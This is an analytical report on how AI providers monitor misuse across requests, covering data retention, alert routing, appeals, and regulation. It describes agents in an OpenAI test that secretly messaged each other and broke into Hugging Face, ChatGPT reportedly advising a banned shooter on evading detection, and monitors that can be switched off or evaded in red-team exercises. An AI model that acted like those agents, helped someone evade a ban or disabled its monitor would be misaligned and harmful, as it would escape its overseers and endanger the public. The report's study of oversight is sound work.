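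A jump in volume or an unfamiliar network address can reveal that a key has been stolen, but the activist's software rotated among the stolen keys so that his traffic blended in with the owners'. The subject of his requests is a better clue than their volume. For example, a restaurant would have no reason to use its booking assistant to look for flaws in WordPress, the website software he exploited. A record of each request's topic would probably be enough to notice the change, but investigators would want the text to find out whom he had attacked.

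### Networks of accounts

Some companies use Claude's answers to train competing models without permission. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fake accounts, an average of about 850 per account. A busy coding agent could produce that number, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary.

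Anthropic finds these networks partly through metadata. It looks for irregular activity that connects accounts to proxy services, which resell access and hide the real customer. It then tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation. When it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Alibaba's software also inserted a fixed prompt into each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Once Anthropic knows the wording, it can recognise the prompt in a single request and block it. Until then, the main clue is the repetition across thousands of accounts. A provider could detect exact repetition by keeping only a hash of the inserted prompt, but the hash would no longer match once the operators changed a word. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful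 ones in a larger campaign.

A network of fake dating apps is stronger evidence that harm can be invisible in a single exchange. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users during two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic writes that the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app.

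That is slightly overstated, since the characters were instructed never to reveal that they were automated. But an honest role-play app might use the same instruction if its users already knew they were talking to software. Comparing conversations would reveal the scale, but someone would still have to check how the studio advertised the apps to know that it was deceiving people.

### Investigations that began with one clue

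In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier, which checks single requests, blocked every exchange associated with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks or months of severe pain, better at spreading and evading immunity.

Anthropic investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' content by using a zero data retention (ZDR) service, and its developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR.

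This is the clearest published example of ZDR helping people avoid scrutiny. Anthropic still discovered the platform, starting from one blocked request. The developers had also done some of their own work through ordinary accounts outside ZDR, which helped Anthropic find it.

In another case, Anthropic first learned of a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Anthropic then traced the account's work for a local radio station and removed the account.

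In both cases, the records mattered mainly after the first clue, when Anthropic wanted to know who else was involved and what they had done. That helps victims and authorities, but it doesn't show that the misuse would have gone unnoticed without the records. Anthropic has also searched stored activity without such a clue. It reviewed 30 days of traffic associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

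### Who reports the cases

Nearly all these cases come from Anthropic, which published the threat report three months after it began requiring retention for its most capable models. OpenAI made a similar claim while previewing a product that compares interactions. Companies that want to keep records, or sell a way of analysing them, have a reason to emphasise attacks that checks on individual requests miss.

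The attacks are probably real. In July, for example, Microsoft independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. But Microsoft's work cannot confirm how Anthropic found the group's accounts, and outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's checks without the stored records.

The sample also depends on what Anthropic can read. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the attacks, and 80% of those accounts involved misuse of Claude Code. Anthropic would have much less information to report about an attacker on Amazon Bedrock or under ZDR. We can't tell from the published cases how many such attackers there are.

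### Agents that work together

Agents that exceed their instructions raise the same question, and some of the evidence about them comes from outside investigators. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, agents meant to work in isolation found a way to message each other and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

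About 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the others. Someone who read just one of those agents' transcripts might see only a strange mistake. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts, which let them work out what the agents were doing together.

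OpenAI ran this test of hacking ability without the safeguards it uses in its products. The test shows that agents can coordinate in ways that are hard to follow from one session, but it doesn't measure how often customers' agents do so.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident also contains evidence that single checks can catch serious misuse. In its coding product, a second model can review risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI tested this reviewer on some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

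Both results benefit from hindsight. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what had gone wrong, and it describes the reviewer's results as preliminary. Still, if those results are correct, a monitor could have flagged the activity without first determining how hundreds of agents were cooperating.

### Alternatives to stored text

Checks on single exchanges have improved. Anthropic found that a classifier that reads the question and answer together cut human testers' successful jailbreaks by more than half, although it required 50% more computing. This helps when an innocent-looking question produces a harmful answer, but less when an attack makes both look harmless.

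The word "single" is also misleading for coding agents, because their software normally sends the conversation so far with each new request. Request 200 can therefore contain the earlier instructions, commands and results, and a live check can read all of them without the provider storing anything between requests.

Attackers also often carry the history from one session to the next. In the 2025 campaign, Claude wrote files that tracked stolen passwords and the progress of each attack. The group that attacked roughly 50 organisations saved target lists and standing instructions so it could resume where it had stopped. When an agent loads such a file, checking that one request can reveal much of the campaign. Attackers can limit this by giving each helper agent only a small job, but the agent that assigns the jobs still needs the larger plan. Attackers could, however, run that agent on another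 company's model.

Metadata would have helped in the 2025 campaign too. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, and Claude took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic used both facts as evidence that software was running the attack. These patterns are weaker evidence of wrongdoing now that many honest customers run agents overnight.

A provider could also keep a record with more detail than metadata but less than a full transcript. The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of record could have contributed to the cases above.

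| What the provider keeps | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, times, volumes and network addresses | Fake accounts that share a proxy service; a stolen key in use from a new place | A thief who imitates the owner's traffic |
| A risk score for each request | An account that sends many mildly suspicious requests | Two harmless-looking requests about the same victim |
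| A hash of repeated instructions | The same inserted prompt in thousands of accounts | The same prompt with one word changed |
| A one-sentence summary of each session | Research on a device, followed by attacks on that device | A detail that seemed unimportant when the software wrote the summary |
| The full text | All of these, including patterns nobody had thought to look for | Work the attacker did with another company's model |

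Summaries are probably the most promising substitute, since they could connect the two hospital requests in the earlier example. But they would have to name the hospital to do that, and a law firm that refuses to let a provider store its contracts might also refuse to let it store a sentence about each one.

Summaries also can't fully replace the original text when an investigator learns a new detail, such as the model of firewall a group has been attacking. That model would appear in last month's summaries only if the software had included it.

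## Who should receive an alert and act on it

An investigator can read a month of someone's requests and still not know whether the target agreed to a security test. The customer could often find out with one phone call, but a dishonest customer would lie. The choice of who receives an alert therefore affects which attacks get stopped and which innocent people lose access.

The provider, the customer or, where there is one, the developer whose product sits between the provider and the end user could receive an alert and act on it. The table compares these options for a customer that is a bank.

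| | Provider | Bank | Developer in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | The text, if it stores any, and similar activity by other customers | Who the user is, what the project is and whether the target gave permission | Who signed up and what they did in the product |
| What it may read | What its contract and retention terms allow | Its own records, within privacy and employment law | What its contract with the bank allows |
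| What it can stop | A request, a labelled user or the whole organisation | The employee, the key and the agent's access to other systems | One user's account |
| Reason to look away | The bank is a valuable customer | Embarrassment, legal liability or its own guilt | The user pays, and admitting a problem could cost the developer its own access |

European data protection law generally requires a processor to follow the controller's instructions, so a provider or developer that handles the bank's text is not free to read it for whatever purpose it likes. The bank has more freedom with its own records, but it needs a lawful reason to monitor its staff and may have to keep most of its security analysts from seeing files on a pending merger.

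Incentives can also push a reviewer to act too quickly. A provider would probably suffer more from a widely reported attack than from wrongly suspending one account, so it has a reason to suspend accounts before investigating. A start-up that depends on one large client has a reason to act too slowly on a warning about that client.

The provider often alerts the holder of the API key first. If the bank uses a coding tool that runs on the developer's key, the provider's customer is the developer, so the provider warns the developer, who may have no right to open the bank's prompts. If the bank supplies its own key, which Webber considers the more legally challenging arrangement, the provider warns the bank. A bank that relies on the developer's key would benefit from a contract that specifies how quickly the developer must forward an alert.

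### One alert at a bank

Suppose a contractor at a bank uses a coding agent on three evenings. On Monday the agent lists the employees of a payments company who can log in remotely. On Tuesday it looks up flaws in that company's remote-access software, and on Wednesday it writes a script to try passwords on the login page. The contractor has no permission to do this, and the bank does not know about it.

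Under Anthropic's 30-day retention, software can connect the three evenings and flag them. One of Anthropic's approved reviewers can read the text and see the target and the script, but not whether the bank ordered the work. The reviewer may see confidential code that the contractor pasted into the session. Anthropic can warn the bank or suspend its access.

Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), a live check has to recognise Wednesday's script without access to Monday's list. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if the check flags a request to one of its cyber models, the request may fail with an error, sometimes partway through an answer. Repeated flags can restrict one user or the whole organisation. The contractor sees the error first, and the bank's security team might learn of it only if the bank's software logs such errors.

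With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's software reads the records in the bank's storage and sends its report to the bank. The bank's security team can then look up the conversations, identify the contractor and call his manager. As Help Net Security pointed out, the bank has to staff the alert queue itself. If the report arrives on Wednesday night and nobody reads it until Friday, the contractor has a day and a half to use the script.

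Private Safety Processing (PSP) gives the bank a full alert too, but OpenAI receives the category and severity and can use them to restrict the account. OpenAI could act while the bank's team was asleep, though it would know very little about the activity it was stopping.

The bank is the best reviewer in this version of the story, because it has the context and wants the contractor stopped.

### A stolen key, a dishonest customer and a false alarm

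Changing one fact can make a good arrangement useless:

| | A thief has the bank's key | The customer is the attacker | The work is an authorised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | The provider can read the requests and warn the bank | The provider can investigate and ban the customer | An outsider reads confidential text and may still misjudge it |
| Ordinary ZDR | Nobody can recover requests that looked harmless | The provider has only what its live checks caught | The bank has to clear itself from its own logs |
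| EFS | The bank can spot the thief, if the thief cannot reach the alerts | The attacker receives the alert | The bank can clear it internally |
| PSP | As with EFS, and OpenAI can restrict the account | OpenAI can restrict the account but cannot read the evidence | The bank can clear it, but OpenAI may already have acted |

Under EFS and PSP, the bank can notice a thief's requests in its own records and cancel the key, if the thief has only the key. A thief who also had an administrator's login to the bank's cloud account might read or delete the alert before the bank reads it. The bank can reduce that risk by sending alerts to a separate system with its own logins.

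If the "bank" is a small lending firm whose owner is running the attack, the EFS alert goes to him. Anthropic said in September that flags go to customers and "their people take it from there". The owner would then learn that the monitor has flagged him, and perhaps for which behaviour. Anthropic's live classifiers might still block some requests. Its eligibility checks might also have kept the firm out of EFS, though those checks are more convincing for an established bank like Wells Fargo than for a new lender.

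PSP handles this case better because OpenAI learns that an alert exists. But the owner could say he was running an authorised test and send only the logs that supported his claim. Thirty-day retention is the best of the four options in this case because Anthropic could read the text, look for other targets and warn the payments company.

EFS could cover more of this gap without giving Anthropic any text. The provider could require the customer to answer each severe alert within a day, and treat failure to answer as a reason to restrict the key. A dishonest owner could still lie, but he would have to do so specifically and in writing, and the provider would know whom to ask if the payments company later reported an attack.

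The most ordinary case is a false alarm, since banks and their suppliers deliberately attack their own systems to test them. FIS, which runs payment systems for financial institutions, told Anthropic that it already tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own infrastructure. The bank's security team could find the signed authorisation for such a test in minutes, without any outsider having to read anything.

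### Getting access back

According to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, an appeal should include the customer's user and organisation IDs, the context of its usage, the dates of any suspected break-in, the steps it has taken since and any unauthorised charges. A bank whose key was stolen could supply all of this without sharing any of its prompts with OpenAI.

A bank contesting a false alarm has a harder choice, because sending the provider the conversations that show what the test involved would reveal the text that ZDR or PSP was meant to protect. It could try sending only the authorisation letter and a confirmation from the company it tested. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company will reverse a penalty if an appeal succeeds and may consider new information, so these documents should count. OpenAI's temporary restrictions for suspicious cyber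 activity last seven days, and customers who need access sooner can contact support.

A person whose Claude account is banned has to log in to it to reach the appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. That could be difficult if a thief has taken over the account. An older version of the page, *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, tied warnings for API customers to violations across their entire API account and gave an email address for disputing the warnings. Under that policy, a bank with forty projects on its account could receive a warning because of violations in one of them.

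A mistaken ban can disrupt a business even if the provider corrects it within a day. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post citing Tom's Hardware, describes how Belo, an Argentine start-up, lost more than 60 Claude accounts after what Belo called a vague notice about a policy violation. The only way to appeal was a Google form. Belo got its access back after about 15 hours.

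Suppose 100 severe alerts from banks turn out to be 90 authorised tests, eight stolen keys and two dishonest customers. A provider that suspended every account at once would stop all ten attacks. If each innocent bank then waited as long as Belo did, the mistakes would cost

90 × 15 = 1,350 hours of lost access.

If the provider instead called each bank and waited an hour for a reply, the innocent banks would lose nothing, but the eight thieves would get another hour and the two dishonest customers would get a warning. The mix of alerts is invented, but the example suggests a compromise, which is to suspend only the key or user behind the alert while the provider waits for an answer. This stops the thief and, if the bank is innocent, interrupts one team's work instead of everyone's. It works only if the bank has given its teams separate keys or labelled its users.

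### When the agent is at fault

If the contractor had asked for a scan of the bank's own server and the agent moved on to the payments company by itself, the contractor would be the person best able to say something had gone wrong, so the provider should tell him at once.

OpenAI has a separate monitor for such cases on its Astra models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it. The monitor does not cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. On the newer Responses interface, it can send alerts about any request, but it stops the agent only if the customer's software uses certain methods to continue a conversation.

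In ChatGPT or Codex, the user can often read the findings and let the agent continue. An API customer cannot resume a stopped conversation, but it can have alerts sent to a server it operates. Each alert contains the request and response IDs and one of four categories: unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity or "other". OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* shows that the reason field is empty for zero data retention (ZDR) requests. The reason would only have described the category, so a ZDR customer loses little if it kept its own record of what the agent did.

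### Finding the person behind the customer

A provider can act against one end user of another firm's product only if it can tell that person's requests from everyone else's. OpenAI can do this using its safety identifier, a label that the developer attaches to each end user's requests. OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that a user has broken its rules on biology or chemistry, it blocks the identifier completely. With its cyber models, OpenAI can also restrict an identifier temporarily, after human review and warnings.

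OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If OpenAI wrongly blocked a vaccine researcher, the developer could restore her access only by giving her a new identifier. A banned abuser would want the same thing, so the developer would have to be sure she wasn't one.

Hashing doesn't fully hide a user's identity. Two developers who hash the same email address with the same method get the same code, so an investigator with a suspect's address could compute the code and look for a match. This could help a provider connect one attacker's accounts at several firms. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret value before hashing. Intermediaries also make matching harder. OpenRouter uses the developer's label to compute its own hashed identifier for providers that require one, and never passes on the original. To warn the person behind that identifier, the provider would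 have to go through OpenRouter and then the developer.

Identity checks tie an account to a person more firmly. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reported that Anthropic had begun asking some users for a physical government ID, for example when they try to use certain capabilities. The report did not specify which capabilities. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID and a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic can consult these records when needed, such as during an appeal, but does not copy the images. Such a check makes it harder for a banned person to return under another name, but it would not have helped against the contractor at the bank, who would have passed it.

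Contract terms give developers a reason to find out who their users are. OpenAI makes its ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance, and it emails a warning to any organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. This pressure works well on a developer that can easily drop one of its thousands of small users, but less well on one whose biggest client is sending the requests.

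### Restricted access for cyber and biology

Providers can also collect the missing context in advance. If OpenAI already knows that a bank employs professional testers, it can consider whether an alert about password scripts reflects their work.

OpenAI's programme for this is Trusted Access for Cyber. An approval at its Daybreak Blue level covers only the person or service, project, model and product that OpenAI reviewed. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. A customer that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, also has to list the network addresses its requests will come from. If OpenAI rejects requests from other addresses, someone who steals the key cannot use it from their own network.

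Even an approved tester could mistype an address and attack the wrong company. OpenAI tells customers to compare each action an agent proposes with the agreed scope, refuse anything outside it and ask a person about unclear cases. Customers have to build this check themselves, and it would catch many mistakes before the provider had any reason to send an alert. Trusted Access also does not include ZDR, so a bank that wants both has to apply for ZDR separately.

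The help pages listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards* include one for its Cyber Verification Program, which has its own security requirements. Anthropic has also reserved some models for defenders. *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for defense. Anthropic warned that models of similar ability would soon be widely available, which would make the defenders' advantage temporary.

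OpenAI runs a special access programme for beneficial life-science work that needs a less restricted service. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes manual vetting of users whom the company exempts from its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Vetting matters more for these users than for ordinary account holders because they face fewer live checks. Anyone who steals an exempt user's key also gets the exemption.

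### Reports to child-protection bodies and police

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention. But on an API, the provider may be able to identify only the developer. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to associate every upload with a user and send safety identifiers. Investigators could then ask the developer for one person's details instead of starting with everyone who used its product.

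Threats of violence are more contentious because the reporting duty that OpenAI cites does not cover them and the provider must judge how serious they are. The dispute became public after a shooter attacked Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia on 10 February 2026. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations before the attack and failed to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

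OpenAI had already banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter once. An investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found that ChatGPT gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's advice to "be clever about it". The Canadian government said the findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

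Court filings that became public in December contain more of the chats. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports, based on these filings, that OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) adds that, according to an amended lawsuit, ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and wrote elaborate mass-shooting scenarios. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and the plaintiffs chose which chats to quote.

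If the lawsuits are accurate, the main problem was OpenAI's decision to ban the shooter's account without telling police, which left the shooter free to return to ChatGPT. More storage or a better detector would not have solved that problem. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own app, so the company had direct access to the conversations and the account, with no customer or developer in between, and its systems had already raised a flag.

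AI providers have reason to be cautious about alerting police, because many people write about violence without planning any. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions fiction, history, politics and fear after an attack in the news as reasons people might do this. If OpenAI reported every conversation flagged for violence, police would visit many harmless people, some of them in a mental health crisis, and others might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. OpenAI says it consults psychiatrists and experts in civil liberties and law enforcement on when to report.

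The allegations suggest when a provider might escalate a case. An elaborate shooting scenario could be part of a novel, and a question about printing a magazine could come from a hobbyist. An innocent explanation is much less likely when both come from someone the company has already banned for violent content. A provider could send such a case to a trained reviewer with the authority to call the police. It should decide whether to call them when it bans the account, because it may not recognise the person afterwards.

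This would be harder on other routes. If the same person used a companion app built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI might have the threatening text but only a hashed identifier for the user, while the developer had the name or email address, and police would need information from both companies. Under PSP, OpenAI would have only a category and severity, so it could urge the developer to look at the conversation but could not tell police what the person had written.

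## Whether competition or outside rules should set the level of monitoring

No law required OpenAI to keep more than a category and severity under Private Safety Processing (PSP), and its business customers didn't want it to. Anthropic's customers also shaped Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which replaced the company's own storage of their text. Most of the people an attacker might harm had no part in either negotiation, which is the main argument for letting governments or outside auditors set the level of monitoring.

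### The undercutting argument

A storage rule drives away some of a provider's customers, while much of the benefit goes to strangers, such as a company whose network an attacker would otherwise have broken into. A provider with strict rules can therefore lose business to one with looser rules, and both may end up with looser rules than either would like.

Suppose two providers each have 100 regulated customers paying $1 million a year. A storage rule at either provider would prevent attacks costing $50 million a year, of which the provider itself would bear $5 million in lawsuits and lost reputation. If only one provider adopts the rule and 30 of its customers leave for the other, it loses

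30 × $1 million = $30 million

to save $5 million. It would probably drop the rule, even though the rule saves other people $45 million. If both adopted the rule, the 30 customers would have no looser provider to go to, and each provider would be $5 million better off.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out what customers lose when someone else stores their text. They are also based on attackers staying with their current provider. If attackers moved to the less strict provider too, one company's rule would prevent much less harm, which strengthens the case for a rule that covers all providers.

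The opposite argument is that the risk of losing those 30 customers pushes a provider to find a way to catch the same attacks without holding its customers' text. If it succeeds, it keeps their business without catching fewer attacks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a related theory, the "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which he argues that a company can raise industry standards by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. But to stay at the frontier a company needs customers, so the same strategy gives it a reason to abandon a rule that drives them away.

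### What happened between June and November

The events of 2026 do not fully support either argument. The table separates how much text the provider holds from whether anyone compares requests over time, two things often grouped together as "monitoring".

| Date in 2026 | Event | Text the provider holds | Comparison across requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic requires 30-day storage for its most capable models | More | More |
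| 19 August | OpenAI previews PSP | Still none under zero data retention (ZDR) | More, once customers adopt it |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces EFS and exempts eligible customers until it is ready | Less | Less for exempt customers |
| Late November | Anthropic opens the EFS beta | None for customers who use their own storage | More than under the exemption |

The best evidence of undercutting is Anthropic's September exemption from its storage rule. In August, Anthropic had called the rule essential and warned that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and wrote that some recent deployments of frontier models had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It presented its own system as a way to avoid this. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic was offering selected customers its strongest generally available model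 without the storage, and the replacement for that storage was still almost three months away.

However, OpenAI's offer probably did not cause Anthropic to design EFS. Help Net Security reported that eight members of a group representing bank security chiefs had spent months working on the system with Anthropic. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic is unlikely to have done all that in the 13 days between the two announcements. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Bloomberg broke the news of Anthropic's plans one day after OpenAI's post. OpenAI may have affected when Anthropic made its announcement or how generous the exemption was, but that is a guess from the dates.

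Competition could still have mattered from the start. OpenAI already offered ZDR in June, so every bank that complained to Anthropic could have switched to OpenAI.

There is also good evidence for the opposite argument. Neither company gave up on comparing requests. OpenAI, which had the looser rule, planned to monitor more. It had checked each ZDR interaction separately, and it started building a system to look across them. The company with the stricter rule still planned to compare requests but to store less data. A simple race to the bottom would not have produced both plans.

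But customers can judge some parts of the new designs much better than others. A bank can confirm where its records are and who holds the key, though it cannot easily tell whether the monitor catches nine attacks in ten or one in ten. Competition rewards improvements that buyers notice, so it will probably do more for privacy than for detection.

The banks are a partial exception. Criminals attack them constantly, so they benefit when Anthropic monitors everyone else's traffic closely, even if they want as little intrusion as possible into their own. Anthropic says its conversations included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A hospital that does not buy Claude had no similar way to influence the design, even though an attacker might target it next year.

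### What is known about the money

Anthropic faced commercial pressure, but nobody has published a figure for what the June rule cost. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, reports that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei previewed the new system on CNBC a week before the announcement and used Salesforce's customer data as his example.

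Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) said OpenAI's preview created a "competitive wedge" against Anthropic. A journalist made that judgement one day after the preview, when OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the document Anthropic filed before its share sale, reports that the company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again in the fourth. The third quarter began three weeks after the retention rule, but any link between the rule and the slowdown is an inference. Anthropic had also been short of computing capacity in May, and it had to withdraw Fable 5 for most of the second half of June because of export controls.

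A customer that refused Fable 5 could stay with Anthropic and keep paying for Claude Opus 4.8 under ZDR. Measuring the damage would require Anthropic to disclose how many ZDR customers declined Fable 5 and how many of those moved their work to another provider.

As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will voluntarily give outside evaluators access to its work, but it will not slow the development of its most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too. This is a broader example of the undercutting problem, and the company may treat an expensive monitoring rule similarly.

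### Duties to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act places the most direct duties on providers. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, including risk from how people use the models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. These developers must also track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

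A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, fills in the details. After releasing a model, a signatory has to keep gathering information about its risks. The methods suggested in the code include user feedback, bug bounties and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has

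- two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach,
- ten days for a death,
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A signatory must also keep its documentation of an incident for at least five years. But the code sets no period for storing ordinary prompts and does not require a provider to compare a customer's requests over time. The reporting deadlines start only when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so it could meet them and still miss an attack because it had stored too little evidence to notice it.

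California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has the same limitation. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

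The California definition is narrow. It covers, for example, a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The fake dating apps in Anthropic's threat report would not qualify, and an agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone would not clearly qualify. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than California passed.

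Congress could replace such state laws. In October, Mowshowitz criticised a leaked Anthropic proposal for a bill that would have replaced a significant part of state law with federal rules. He thought the draft contained good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing.

A law can require providers to report material without requiring them to monitor for it. The US statute that requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material also states that it does not require them to search for such material.

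Rules on checking customers' identities are less advanced. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some foreign training of large AI models. The proposal appears never to have become a final rule, and it might not have covered people who only send questions to a model, because it concerned those who rent computing power. Microsoft was still calling for wider customer checks in its December 2026 proposals, which suggests that cloud companies do not yet have a general duty to run them.

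### Limits on storing and reading text

By contrast, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep that data only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a specific number of days. A provider could defend storing data for 30 days if it showed that it needed that long to detect serious attacks.

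The new systems may make that defence harder to sustain. If Anthropic can run the same monitoring on records in a customer's own account, a regulator could reasonably ask why Anthropic needs to hold anyone's text itself. Anthropic might answer that small customers cannot run their own storage, or that it needs to compare accounts belonging to different companies. Both answers have some merit, but Anthropic would have to justify them.

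A second problem is the provider's legal role. Anthropic describes itself as a processor on its own API. But under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. A provider that insists on storing data for its own safety reasons, against the customer's wishes, looks at least partly like a controller. Regulators and courts would have to decide to what extent it is one.

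The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. Health and financial rules protect some text, but for the rest a business depends mainly on its contract with the provider.

Neither the EU nor California has passed a law that decides the question at the centre of the 2026 dispute. The AI Act and SB 53 require developers to manage and report risks, and data protection law limits what data they may keep. A provider that stores text for 30 days and one that stores none could both comply.

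### METR's reviews and the evidence Anthropic withheld

Outsiders rely largely on what a provider chooses to show them when judging whether its monitoring works. The most detailed public test of this involves METR and Anthropic's August risk report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

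Their doubts about monitoring came partly from examples in the internal version of the report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version does state that monitoring misses some of the company's internal agent use and that there are simple ways to switch it off. Anthropic left out the details so that they would not reach search engines or the training data of future models.

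That is a sensible reason to withhold them, since a list of ways to disable a monitor would help an attacker and possibly a misbehaving model. But the published evidence can then make a monitor look better than it is, and readers can't correct for this without help from someone who has seen the unpublished evidence.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

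METR has also tested monitoring systems directly. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week attempt by one staff member to get past part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, published in March, and a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, published in October. These exercises are better evidence than a report review because someone tried to beat the monitor. Both found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that weak spots are common, though the list does not give their severity.

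Anthropic widened METR's access on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

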